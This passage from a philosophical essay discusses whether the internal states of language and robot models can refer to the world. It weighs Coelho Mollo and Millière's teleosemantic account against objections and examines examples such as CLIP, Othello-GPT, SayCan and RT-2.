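He also argues that Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics outside the conditions that made it convincing. A frog whose visual system fails to track flies goes hungry. A model faces no such consequence, since training selects it for producing acceptable language. Any connection between its selection history and the world comes from the human raters. This argument is close to the objection that raters reward what seems true, and it is just as strong against human feedback. It is weaker when a model is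 trained to write software that a computer has to run, because failure then doesn't depend on a rater's view of the language.

Cojocariu also argues, less convincingly, that language can never deliver referential grounding itself, because every attempt to specify it produces another description. But a theory of grounding only needs to identify which systems have it. Similarly, a description of digestion can be good enough to identify which animals digest grass, even though it can't perform digestion itself.

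He also may not be discussing the same thing. He follows a school of philosophy which holds that animals without language are directed at the world but have no content, so the cat's connection to the mouse can't be true or false. If so, he has described something a language model lacks without explaining why its states couldn't have content in another way. His strongest point may be that no conversation with a model can distinguish a real connection to the world from a sufficiently good command of language. The example of an octopus that the castaways never detect shows the same thing. Evidence from training histories and interventions doesn't have this limitation, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the model's answers are.

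### Cameras and robot arms

In the journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière still argue that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's internal states to be about the world. For example, they consider CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, a poor candidate for referential grounding because its training rewards it only for recognising which pictures and captions belong together, not for getting the world right.

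This verdict is hard to reconcile with their argument about prediction. A network can match captions to new pictures more efficiently if it tracks what the pictures show, just as Othello-GPT can predict moves more efficiently if it tracks the board. If efficiency gave Othello-GPT's states for discs a function that concerns the board, it is unclear why it wouldn't give CLIP's states for dogs a function that concerns dogs.

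Their verdict on SayCan is easier to defend. This system used a language model to break a spoken request into simple actions, which a separate controller then carried out with a robot. The robot gave the model's words new effects, but its successes and failures never changed the model's weights, so they don't help explain why the model's internal states are as they are. If the robot dropped a cup, for example, the model's state for "cup" and the history that produced it stayed the same.

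More recent systems connect the two. Robot models such as RT-2 start from a model trained on pictures and text, which is then trained further to turn camera images and instructions into movements. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training data combine images and language with the robot's joint positions and actions. They argue that training selects some of these systems' internal states because they help choose actions that have the intended effect. For example, training would keep a state that tracks the edge of a cup because it helps the robot pick up cups. That would tie the state's function directly to a physical result, without relying on a rater's judgment.

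How directly training connects a model to the world depends on what the training rewards. If a robot model only learns to copy recorded movements, its loss measures the distance between its movements and the demonstrator's, so a movement that matches closely but misses the cup still scores well. The model is then connected to the world through the person who gave the demonstration, much as a language model is connected to it through writers. If training instead rewards the robot for holding the cup at the end, a movement that misses the cup earns no reward, even if it closely matches the demonstration.

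Coelho Mollo and Millière add that it may be wrong to look for content only in the language model. Many systems now combine a model with stored notes, search tools and programs that it can run. For example, the model might have recorded a cup's location in a file earlier. The whole system over several minutes, or one component with its own history, could then be what represents the cup's position.

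They also take seriously the possibility that a model's states have content that matches no human concept. Its training differs greatly from an animal's life, and the distinctions that help it predict text or earn a reward may not match the categories people find useful. A state could track some mixture of how dangerous an animal is and how often people write about it, for which no language has a word. A probe trained to find "wolf" would then partly succeed, and researchers might mistake an accurate representation of this mixture for a rough representation of wolves.
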